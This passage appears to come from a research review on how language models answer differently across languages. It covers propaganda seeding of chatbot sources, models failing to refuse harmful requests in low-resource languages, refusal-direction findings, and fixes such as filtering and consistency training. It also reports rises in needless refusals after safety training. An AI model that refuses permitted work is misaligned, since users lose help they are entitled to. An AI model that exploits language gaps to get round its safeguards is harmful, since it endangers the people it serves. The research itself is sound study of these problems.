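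Articles from all sides made every model more consistent across languages than articles from one side did. But they also made the models' English answers agree least with Wikipedia, and so least accurate by that standard. Across all conditions, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, while Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8.

The researchers gave the models these articles at the time of answering, without retraining them, so the results don't show how the models would answer after pretraining on the articles. The researchers also chose which country's media to retrieve for each question, and a real search engine might return a different mix.

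### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material in many languages. According to ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, most of the material comes from pro-Russian Telegram channels and some from Russian state media. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). An article by the Australian university UTS (2025) cites a count of about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries, and the Wikipedia article *Pravda network* refers to more than fifty languages, including Scottish Gaelic.

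The network almost certainly relies on machine translation, since people could hardly translate thousands of articles a day into dozens of languages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the network has used AI tools but doesn't estimate how much of its text is machine-translated.

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They asked about each claim in an innocent, a leading and a malicious way. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, according to a copy of their report in the AI Incident Database.

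Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. In April 2025 they put 13 English prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They criticise the NewsGuard audit for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

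The two rates come from different questions. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard. Three of the 13 concerned well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked, and all 34 Pravda citations came from the other ten, which covered narrow subjects such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, so searches find mainly unreliable ones.

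Data voids don't rule out deliberate manipulation, because a network can look for subjects that nobody else covers and publish about them. Data voids should also be more common in low-resource languages. A Scottish Gaelic article about Ukraine has far fewer competitors than an English one, so the network could have more influence in Gaelic even with poor translations, although these English prompts can't test that.

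*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) compared answers about the war in Ukraine in five larger languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The language of the question made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each for French and German, a gap that could easily be chance. The wording mattered more. Neutral questions led to such sources in 11% of answers, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

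In one case, ChatGPT cited the same English article from RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, when asked a question in German, Italian and Spanish. The publisher reached users of three languages without translating anything, because the chatbot's search returned an English page for questions in other languages. Maristany de las Casas counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

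### Search or training

The chatbot audits mainly show how models behave when they can search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Training is also unlikely to explain much of their result, because DFRLab found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, four months before the audit came out. However, chatbots could have learned the same claims from the Russian outlets and Telegram channels that the network copies, and some developers run their own crawlers.

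By November 2025, the number of pages had grown to about 40,000. That is tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl, but these pages could matter on subjects that few others cover. Some developers now remove the network's sites from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

DFRLab gave the openings of known articles to the largest version of Llama 3.1, with no search or post-training, to test whether crawled propaganda ends up in a model. The model completed a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, almost word for word. It did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without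 memorising them. The test couldn't cover the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

A model that can reproduce an article may not express its views when answering a question. To separate the influence of training data from that of search results, a study would need to ask one model the same political questions in several languages, with search on and off. It would also need a same-language baseline, because answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't. Alyukov and colleagues compared repeated answers to an identical English prompt and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers differed in whether they supported a false claim in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

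## Refusals in languages with much and with little training data

Few people would want a chatbot that refuses to help with a serious crime in English but helps in Hausa, yet GPT-4 sometimes did this. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave it the same malicious requests in nine high-resource languages, such as Chinese and French, and nine low-resource ones, such as Hausa and Urdu. The model is now old, but they also looked for the cause of the gap between languages, and researchers still cite their explanation.

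### Harmful, refused and irrelevant answers

Shen and colleagues translated the requests from English with NLLB, the system that also produced the TransWebEdu corpus, and used it to translate the answers back. GPT-4 then sorted the English versions into three groups. An answer was harmful if it was on topic and contained harmful content, harmless if the model recognized the malicious intent and refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsensical or missed the request. Two rates summarize the results:

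$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all answers}}$$

In Hausa, 76% of answers were relevant (the following rate), and 32% of those were harmful (the harmful rate). Out of every 100 answers, then, 24 were irrelevant, about 24 were harmful and about 52 were refusals. The other low-resource languages had following rates of 65–82% and harmful rates of 25–38%. In the high-resource languages, the following rate was at least 98% and the harmful rate was at most 2%.

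### Safety training on translated data

To see whether safety training would close the gap, Shen and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, before any post-training. They trained it on examples of harmful requests and ethical answers, which they had machine-translated from English. The training covered five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones. The harmful rate fell from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. (They print a reduction of 23 points for the first group, apparently because they subtracted from the second group's starting rate.)

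The table also includes Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the average rates.

| Version of Llama 2 | Languages | Following rate | Harmful rate | Harmful answers per 100 | Refusals per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | High-resource | 33.0% | 77.4% | 26 | 7 |
| Before safety training | Low-resource | 24.8% | 80.4% | 20 | 5 |
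| After translated safety data | High-resource | 37.8% | 57.4% | 22 | 16 |
| After translated safety data | Low-resource | 28.2% | 70.6% | 20 | 8 |
| Meta's chat version | High-resource | 90.8% | 35.6% | 32 | 58 |
| Meta's chat version | Low-resource | 36.8% | 57.0% | 21 | 16 |

In the low-resource languages, training on translated data hardly changed the number of harmful answers. The harmful rate fell because the model refused slightly more often and gave fewer irrelevant answers. Meta's chat version gave more harmful answers per 100 requests in the high-resource languages, because it usually understood what the user wanted. A poor grasp of a language can make a model both less likely to refuse and less useful to someone with bad intentions.

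### Was pretraining the cause?

Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably originates in pretraining, where the model saw too little text in the low-resource languages. Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses at similar rates in high- and low-resource languages. A gap appeared afterwards, but the safety data was balanced across languages, so a shortage of safety examples in some of them can't explain it. Training on safety data in a single low-resource language also didn't help.

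However, the same amount of data can differ in quality between languages. NLLB probably translates less well into Kamba, a language of Kenya, than into French, and a model learns little from a garbled refusal. Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model, which scores answers to guide further training. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than guessing. They attribute this to pretraining too, but translation would produce the same result if it had blurred the difference between the answers. Researchers could check this by translating the pairs back into English and testing the reward model on them. If it still did well, the translations must have kept the difference.

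Later work suggests that the quality of translated safety data matters. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. In one of these, by Paul and colleagues on Hindi, 40,000 translated training examples filtered for quality worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. But Hindi has far more native text than Kamba, so better translations might help less in Kamba.

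Weak instruction-following is harder to separate from scarce pretraining text as a cause of the gap in harmful answers between languages, because scarce text could also weaken instruction-following. Llama 2 already gave fewer relevant answers in the low-resource languages before its safety training, and the safety examples weren't designed to teach it to follow ordinary instructions. A fairer test would first train the model to follow harmless requests about equally well in every language. If the gap then disappeared, poor instruction-following would be the more immediate cause.

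The judging may also have distorted the results. GPT-4 read back-translations, and translation could turn a clumsy refusal into nonsense or lose the harmful part of an answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say they couldn't afford a high-quality human evaluation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a different AI judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili and Malay, so judging errors don't simply increase as training data shrinks. Errors of this size could explain much of the gap in Llama 2 after safety training, but probably not all of the gap in GPT-4.

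Only one of Shen and colleagues' comparisons involved different pretraining. They gave the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that, by their account, was further pretrained on translation data including low-resource languages. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. The extra text may have helped a little in both groups, but this result doesn't show that a shortage of low-resource text caused the gap. That shortage remains a plausible cause, as does poor translation of the safety data.

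### A shared signal for refusal

If a model shares representations across languages, learning to refuse requests in English could also make it refuse them in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in several open models and 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They averaged a model's activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, and treated the difference between the averages as the model's refusal direction. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Strengthening activations along the direction found in English, German or Thai also made the models refuse more often in the other languages.

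The models still refused less reliably in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, so the shared signal is weaker when it is needed. On a measure where higher scores mean clearer separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it refused nearly all the harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues think the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful requests form a tight cluster that still isn't well separated from the harmless ones.

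Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic), and tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The resource classes in the table run from 0 (least resources) to 5 (most).

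| Language | Resource class | Native speakers | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 0.046 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 0.065 | 92.0% |

The last column counts every answer that wasn't a refusal, which could include nonsense. By this measure, GPT-4's Hausa answers would score 48%, from 24 harmful answers and 24 irrelevant ones. In Belarusian, a stricter measure of whether the attack succeeded gave about 16% instead of 24.7%. The model's failure to refuse in Tajik may therefore be less dangerous than it looks from the 92% score.

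The refusal signal in Belarusian was close to the one in English. Strengthening the English signal cut the rate of missed refusals to 1% in Belarusian, but only roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. In those two languages, the signal found at the usual depth in the network was nearly unrelated to the English one and had little reliable effect in any language, though a more similar signal appeared at other depths. Ivanova concludes that languages share the signal to varying degrees, and that it works best between languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

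This finding comes from one model and machine-translated requests. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir. If the finding holds, shared representations may help least in languages with little training data, where they are most needed. Neither study tested whether paired text would bring the Bashkir signal closer to the English one.

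### Recent tests by language

AI safety institutes and other official bodies from several countries carried out the ten-language test that Vij and colleagues describe. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but didn't identify which model had which results. Human annotators accepted an answer if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. Averaged over the languages, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English rate.

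The gaps didn't closely follow the amount of available text. On requests designed to get past safeguards, results were worst in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some types of harm, so the gap depends heavily on the model. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The English answers on which the AI judge and the annotators disagreed often began with a warning, followed by information that could count as an attempt to help. A model may be able to offer more help in the language it handles best, though this is an inference.

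Individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. In Cantonese, which the annotators tested only on privacy and intellectual property, unacceptable answers were about as common as in English. But some requests got an acceptable answer in only one of the two languages, and that language was equally likely to be English or Cantonese. Most of these differences came from the models' answers rather than from how the annotators judged them.

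Some differences in refusals are legitimate localization. One request concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Refusing to reproduce the poem may be right where it is still under copyright but is needless in Canada. Refusals can also differ in tone. Vij and colleagues report that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes offered a legal alternative or advised against the plan without explicitly refusing. An automated judge that looks for an explicit refusal could count these answers as failures.

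Translated tests can also miss local dangers. Inuwa-Dutse, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b described toxic local products as safe for people when used in Hausa. Requests translated from English would be unlikely to include those products.

Needless refusals also matter, because a model that refused everything in Hindi would appear perfectly safe in a test of harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for both harmful requests and needless refusals, using single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The table shows results with and without the standing instructions Anthropic gives its models on its consumer site.

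| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, without instructions | With instructions | Needless refusals, without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

These figures combine all seven languages, but they still limit how large the gaps between languages can be. If each language had the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's overall rate of 99.53% harmless answers would put its worst language at 96.7% or higher. Its 94.67% without instructions allows a much larger gap, since six languages could score 99% and the seventh only 69%. Likewise, Sonnet 5's overall rate of 1.54% needless refusals could include a rate of nearly 11% in one language.

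The actual gaps may be much smaller. *Section 8* of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview reports "minimal differences" between the same seven languages. Overall, that model gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests and needlessly refused 0.06% of legitimate ones.

All seven are major languages, so these results are weak evidence about Hausa or Tajik. The measure could also mislead in low-resource languages. Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm, which presumably includes irrelevant answers. If so, 76% of GPT-4's Hausa answers in Shen and colleagues' test would count as harmless, although only 52% of the answers were refusals.

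### Amount of text or share of translated text

Lemofouet and colleagues also cover remedies such as consistency training, but they identify uneven pretraining coverage, meaning how well pretraining represents each language, as the main obstacle to safety in low-resource languages. Their sources for this conclusion include Shen and colleagues, so the review isn't fully independent support for it. They don't discuss what share of a language's pretraining text is translated, and Shen, Wang and Ivanova and their colleagues didn't measure it, so none of this work links refusal gaps to translated text separately from the amount of text.

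In Ivanova's results, refusals are rarer in languages with less training data, but these languages also tend to have more machine-translated text, so either could explain the result. The comparison with ALMA can't separate the two explanations, because no other version of Llama 2 was trained on the same amount of native text in place of ALMA's data.

However, the amount of text can't explain every gap. All three models for which Wang and colleagues list results by language more often failed to refuse in Japanese than in Polish, although Japanese has abundant web text. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 25% of the time in Japanese and 9% in Polish. The automated judge may have missed some polite Japanese refusals, but in the official test, human annotators also found weak safeguards in Japanese. Differences in post-training could be responsible.

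Adding training text in a neglected language may also make a model less safe, whether or not the text is translated. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training a model on a new language after its safety training weakened its refusals, even when the new text was harmless. If a model refused less after training on translated Hausa pages, researchers would need to compare it with one trained on the same amount of text originally written in Hausa before blaming the translation.

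## Ways to reduce inconsistency, and their costs

Developers can change the text a model learns from, train it to give matching answers in different languages, or adjust its activations while it answers. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on knowledge and refusals, and much less on moral or political answers.

### Cleaning and adding text

If bad translations make a model's answers less consistent, removing the worst of them should help. For *TildeOpen LLM*, an open model for 34 European languages, developers checked the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and blocked the poor machine-translated ones they found. They also filtered sentence pairs with a program that estimates translation quality, using a separate cutoff for each language pair because the program's scores vary widely between languages.

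The evidence that such cleaning works comes from tests of language skill, not values. For example, Doshi and colleagues' filter closed much of the gap between translated and native Hindi text on comprehension tests. A quality score may also miss the errors that matter most for values, such as a dropped "not". Strict filtering also removes text from small languages, which have little to begin with. TildeOpen's developers repeated text in those languages up to 2.5 times, so any bad translations that got through the filters had more influence.

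Native text could supply what translations lack. TransWebLLM gained almost nine points on Indonesian cultural reasoning after further training on general web text, though some was probably translated. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, describes CARE, a post-training method that used native speakers' preferences to improve models' cultural awareness. But if Korean and Spanish speakers prefer different answers, training on their preferences should make the model suit each group better but be less consistent across languages.

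Safety data has a similar weakness when developers only translate it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Some requests were plain translations, and others referred to local groups, events or institutions. The local versions exposed failures that the translations missed, although for most models they didn't draw out harmful answers more often on average.

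### Filtering by publisher and topic

A quality filter doesn't remove well-written propaganda, so TildeOpen's developers also filtered by source and subject. In every language, they removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and sites on other blocklists. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This last step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

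The developers describe removing sanctioned sites as a legal obligation, because the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022. They cite no such obligation for the topic filter, arguing instead that Russian law suppresses one side of these debates. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can face up to 15 years in prison, and other restrictions effectively criminalize dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. A model trained on the surviving text could treat the views that censorship permits as what Russian speakers generally think.

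However, choosing what to filter is a value judgment. The developers decided which subjects were suspect and applied the topic filter only to Russian. It probably also removed Russian exiles' criticism of the war and Russian-speaking Latvians' discussions of their own history. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

They justify treating Russian differently by saying that media in their other languages can express a range of views. That is doubtful for some of those languages. For Serbian, one of the model's main languages, Li, Haider and colleagues found that nearly 7% of web pages in Latin script came from state-controlled outlets. But keeping all the Russian text would also be a choice of values, because it would let Russian censors shape what the model learns.

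The effect on the model's answers is unknown. The developers ran no bias tests, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. If the filter works as intended, the model should draw more on other languages when a Russian speaker asks about the war, which would make its answers more consistent. To check this without repeating the whole training run, researchers could continue pretraining on the removed documents, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese scripted news, and compare the model's answers in several languages before and after.

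### Where cultural content drops out

Local material in pretraining may have little influence if later training contains almost none. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from training data, benchmarks and real conversations. They counted an example as cultural if it involved anything from food and festivals to social norms and stereotypes.

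| Dataset | Use | Share of cultural examples |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Training to follow instructions | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 0.8% |
| Aya | Training to follow instructions | 68.0% |

Much of the drop in cultural share comes from subject matter. Mathematics makes up about 42% of the labelled Dolci examples and 89% of those from OpenThoughts. The drop isn't inevitable, since Aya, written by a multilingual community of volunteers, has as large a cultural share as the pretraining text.

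The decline is also less steady than the title suggests, because UltraFeedback has a larger share of cultural content than Dolci. The labelling probably exaggerates the decline too. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data, and a long web page is more likely than a prompt to mention something cultural, such as a festival, in passing.

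They then tried to restore cultural skills. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages, which produced 3.1 million examples. In one experiment, they further trained an existing model with 3.35 billion parameters on only the cultural examples, which numbered about 475,000. In another, they trained the model's base version on all the examples, with and without labels for culture, place, subject, task and language. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

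| Test | Further training on cultural examples | Adding labels to all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Local everyday knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Social bias | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Selecting cultural examples had almost no benefit and made the model worse at mathematics. The labels helped with social norms, the outcome closest to values, but the researchers added all the labels at the same time, so the cultural ones may not have caused the improvement. The non-English examples were translations, so the model mostly saw the same cultural material in 67 languages. Examples written separately in each language might have worked better. The tests measured accuracy, not whether the model's answers became more alike across languages.

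### Training for the same answer

In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to give consistent answers across languages. Their method needs questions and candidate answers in two languages, but not labels showing which answers are correct.

They start by keeping a frozen copy of the original model, ρ. For a question x with a possible answer y, they look up the probability that ρ gives to y. They also look up the probability it gives to the translated answer, y′, when it gets the translated question, x′. The new model, π, should then minimize

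$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \rho(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term measures how far the new model has moved from the original in the same language. The second rewards answers that the original model considered likely in the other language, and β sets the size of the reward. If each answer has exactly one translation, the best possible model is

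$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\;\rho(y'\mid x')^{\beta}$$

Liu and colleagues calculate the scores the best model would give and train the new model to reproduce them. This avoids generating new answers at every step of training, which minimizing the first formula directly would require.

Each language has its own β. If the two β values multiply to 1, the best model ranks the answers in the same order in both languages. The values also determine in which language the model's answers change more. Suppose a model judges an act acceptable with a probability of 80% in English and 30% in Hindi. For these invented numbers, the formula gives the following results.

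| Setting | β for English | β for Hindi | "Acceptable" in English | "Acceptable" in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 80% | 30% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| English as anchor | 0.1 | 10 | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| Hindi as anchor | 10 | 0.1 | Under 0.1% | 33% |

The model can therefore end up consistent on either verdict. Equal weights favour the language in which the model was more confident, so they aren't neutral. With unequal weights, the model can also become far more certain in the language whose answer shifts than it was in either language before.

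Favouring a model's more confident answers makes sense for factual questions. Liu and colleagues found that one model's probabilities on exam questions were more spread out when its answers were wrong. On a moral question, however, a model might be more confident in English only because it was trained on more English text.

The method worked well on exam questions that test knowledge. After training in 12 languages at once, the five models in the main comparison became more consistent, with RankC scores rising by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Their accuracy outside English also rose, by 0.5 to 9.6 points, so part of the gain in consistency came from more answers being right. The clearest evidence of a separate effect comes from Aya Expanse, whose consistency rose by 5.3 points while its accuracy rose by only 0.5.

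Training Qwen2.5 on 390 economics questions also raised its consistency in anatomy, genetics and mathematics by 10 to 11 points. This helps when training data is scarce, but it could make it hard to limit consistency to subjects where answers should agree across languages.

An experiment with English and Swahili shows how much the weights matter. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

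| Setting | RankC | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | – | – |
| Equal weights | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English as anchor | 56.6 | About the same | +4.2 |
| Swahili as anchor | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

The most consistent version was also the least accurate in English. With English as the anchor, 54% of the Swahili answers changed, compared with 19% of the English ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile on exam questions that the model answers better in English. On moral questions, the same setting would replace the model's Swahili judgments with its English ones, whether or not the English ones were better.

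Liu and colleagues warn that strictly enforcing consistency could erase legitimate differences between cultures. They also suggest using the method on reworded prompts. That may be the safer place to start with moral questions, because it could remove changes in verdict caused by wording without favouring any language's norms.

### Training for the same refusal

Agreement across languages is easier to defend for refusals of serious harm. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary safety training in one language with a second objective that makes the model represent translations of the same prompt similarly. Only the prompts are translated, so the method doesn't need good training answers in Swahili or Kurdish.

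For each prompt, they take the model's activation at the last token in each of m languages, pass it through a simple linear layer and scale it to length 1. They then put the results side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁ to σₘ, from largest to smallest. If all the activations point the same way, only the first is above zero. Training therefore minimizes

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

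where τ is a constant. With two languages, unrelated activations have singular values of 1 and 1, while identical ones have 1.41 and 0, which gives a lower loss.

The table shows the share of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Preference training (DPO) teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. SDRRL is an earlier method that trains a model on its own answers from well-resourced languages, paired with translations. Agreement is the share of language pairs in which the two answers were both safe or both unsafe, so it equals 1 minus the average flip rate.

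| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93% | 6% | 12% | 60% | 50% |
| SDRRL | 57% | 64% | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| Preference training | 99% | 7% | 17% | 66% | 54% |
| Preference training with the consistency objective | 99% | 93% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

SDRRL made the languages more alike partly by making the model much less safe in English. The consistency objective instead brought the weaker languages close to the English level. Much of the final agreement follows from the high safety rates. The agreement figures can't be exact. Bu and colleagues report 99.9% for Gemma 2, but its safety rates differ too much between languages for agreement to exceed about 98.5% on the same prompts.

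Even so, these results strongly support the idea that shared representations can carry refusals from one language to another. Like Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* traces refusal gaps to a weak separation of harmful from harmless prompts. Making Swahili activations more like English ones could strengthen that separation. But Bu and colleagues forced the activations to be similar in post-training, so paired text in pretraining may not have the same effect.

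Other methods have had mixed results. Lemofouet and colleagues report that MPO, which is meant to make a model prefer safe answers over unsafe ones equally strongly in every language, consistently outperforms standard preference training. In Bu and colleagues' test, however, only 4% of Qwen's Swahili answers were safe after MPO. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe an attempt to train open models to copy a stronger model's answers. When those answers weren't filtered, the training raised the attack success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points, because ambiguous refusals made confusing training examples.

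In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how far English refusal training carries over to other languages without a consistency objective. They took versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, and trained them to refuse again with examples either in English only or in 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers.

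| Model | Training examples | Six high-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | English | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | English | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For the larger model, training in 12 languages was clearly better, though it also used 12 times as many examples. For the smaller model, English examples worked better in the lower-resource languages, but the share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Czech speaker might therefore get a safe answer in the wrong language. General knowledge barely changed in either model, but the smaller one lost some fluency, mainly in the lower-resource languages.

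Safety training can also increase needless refusals. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of translated harmful requests, compared with 10.1% for its predecessor. But it refused 25.1% of the harmless requests, up from 10.2%. The true rates of needless refusal may be lower, because expert raters agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless requests they checked were harmless. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), however, reports that training only the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour across languages left needless refusals about as common as before.

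### Options for moral verdicts

No one appears to have tested training a model to give matching verdicts on moral dilemmas across languages. A simpler option is to have the model always work in one language, for example by translating each prompt into English first. However, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or lose the intent behind a request.

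Another option is to leave the prompt unchanged and have the model always reason in the same language. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove much of the difference in severity between English and Chinese. It wouldn't remove all the flips, because the language of the dilemma matters too. If the fixed language were English, both options would also give everyone the verdicts the model reaches in English.

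### What agreement costs in local knowledge

Han and colleagues used two measures to assess the downside of making a model's languages more alike. "Transfer" is the change in accuracy on questions with the same answer everywhere, and "localization" is the change on questions whose answers depend on local culture. They removed place names from the local questions, so the model had to infer, for example, that a question in Greek concerned Greece.

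The two versions of Gemma trained on translated instructions were part of a comparison of four methods in six languages other than English. The changes are in percentage points.

| Method | How it works | Shared knowledge | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | Trains on translated instructions and answers | +0.9 | Fell least of the trained versions |
| Middle-layer matching | Also trains for similar activations across translations | +2.3 | Fell |
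| Cross-lingual optimization | Rewards an answer in the question's language over the same answer in another | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| English steering | Moves activations towards English while the model answers | +0.3 | Fell |

The three training methods used translations of the same 6,000 English instructions and answers. Content imported from English could therefore explain some of the loss, but not why the loss was larger with some methods than others. Training on instructions originally written in each language would help separate the effect of imported content from that of the training method.

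Part of the loss may also come from the test. For Spanish, the right answers were those for Spain, so an answer that was right for Mexico could count as wrong. But the models did drift towards English-speaking countries. About 40% of the local questions offered an American or British answer, and the models chose it more often as training went on.

Steering can partly reverse this. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector, v, to its activations, h, in one layer:

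$$\tilde h = h + \gamma v$$

Here γ sets the strength. For English steering, v is the average difference between the activations for English questions and for their translations. For local steering, v is the average difference between the activations for questions that name a place and for the same questions without the place name. Applying local steering to the middle of the instruction-tuned model raised its local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, so training had suppressed some local knowledge without erasing it.

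English steering worked best at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers, and local steering at layer 28. At layer 28 the two steering vectors were nearly perpendicular, so adding one hardly interfered with the other. Using each at its best layer improved both shared and local knowledge compared with English steering alone. It also reduced how often the model chose American and British answers, by up to 4%.

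The versions trained with middle-layer matching and cross-lingual optimization benefited less. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is permanently lost, although another method might still recover it. Steering may also work better in some models than in others. When Ai and colleagues copied activations from English statements into statements that mixed two languages, a 1-billion-parameter Llama became more consistent, but an 8-billion-parameter one did not.

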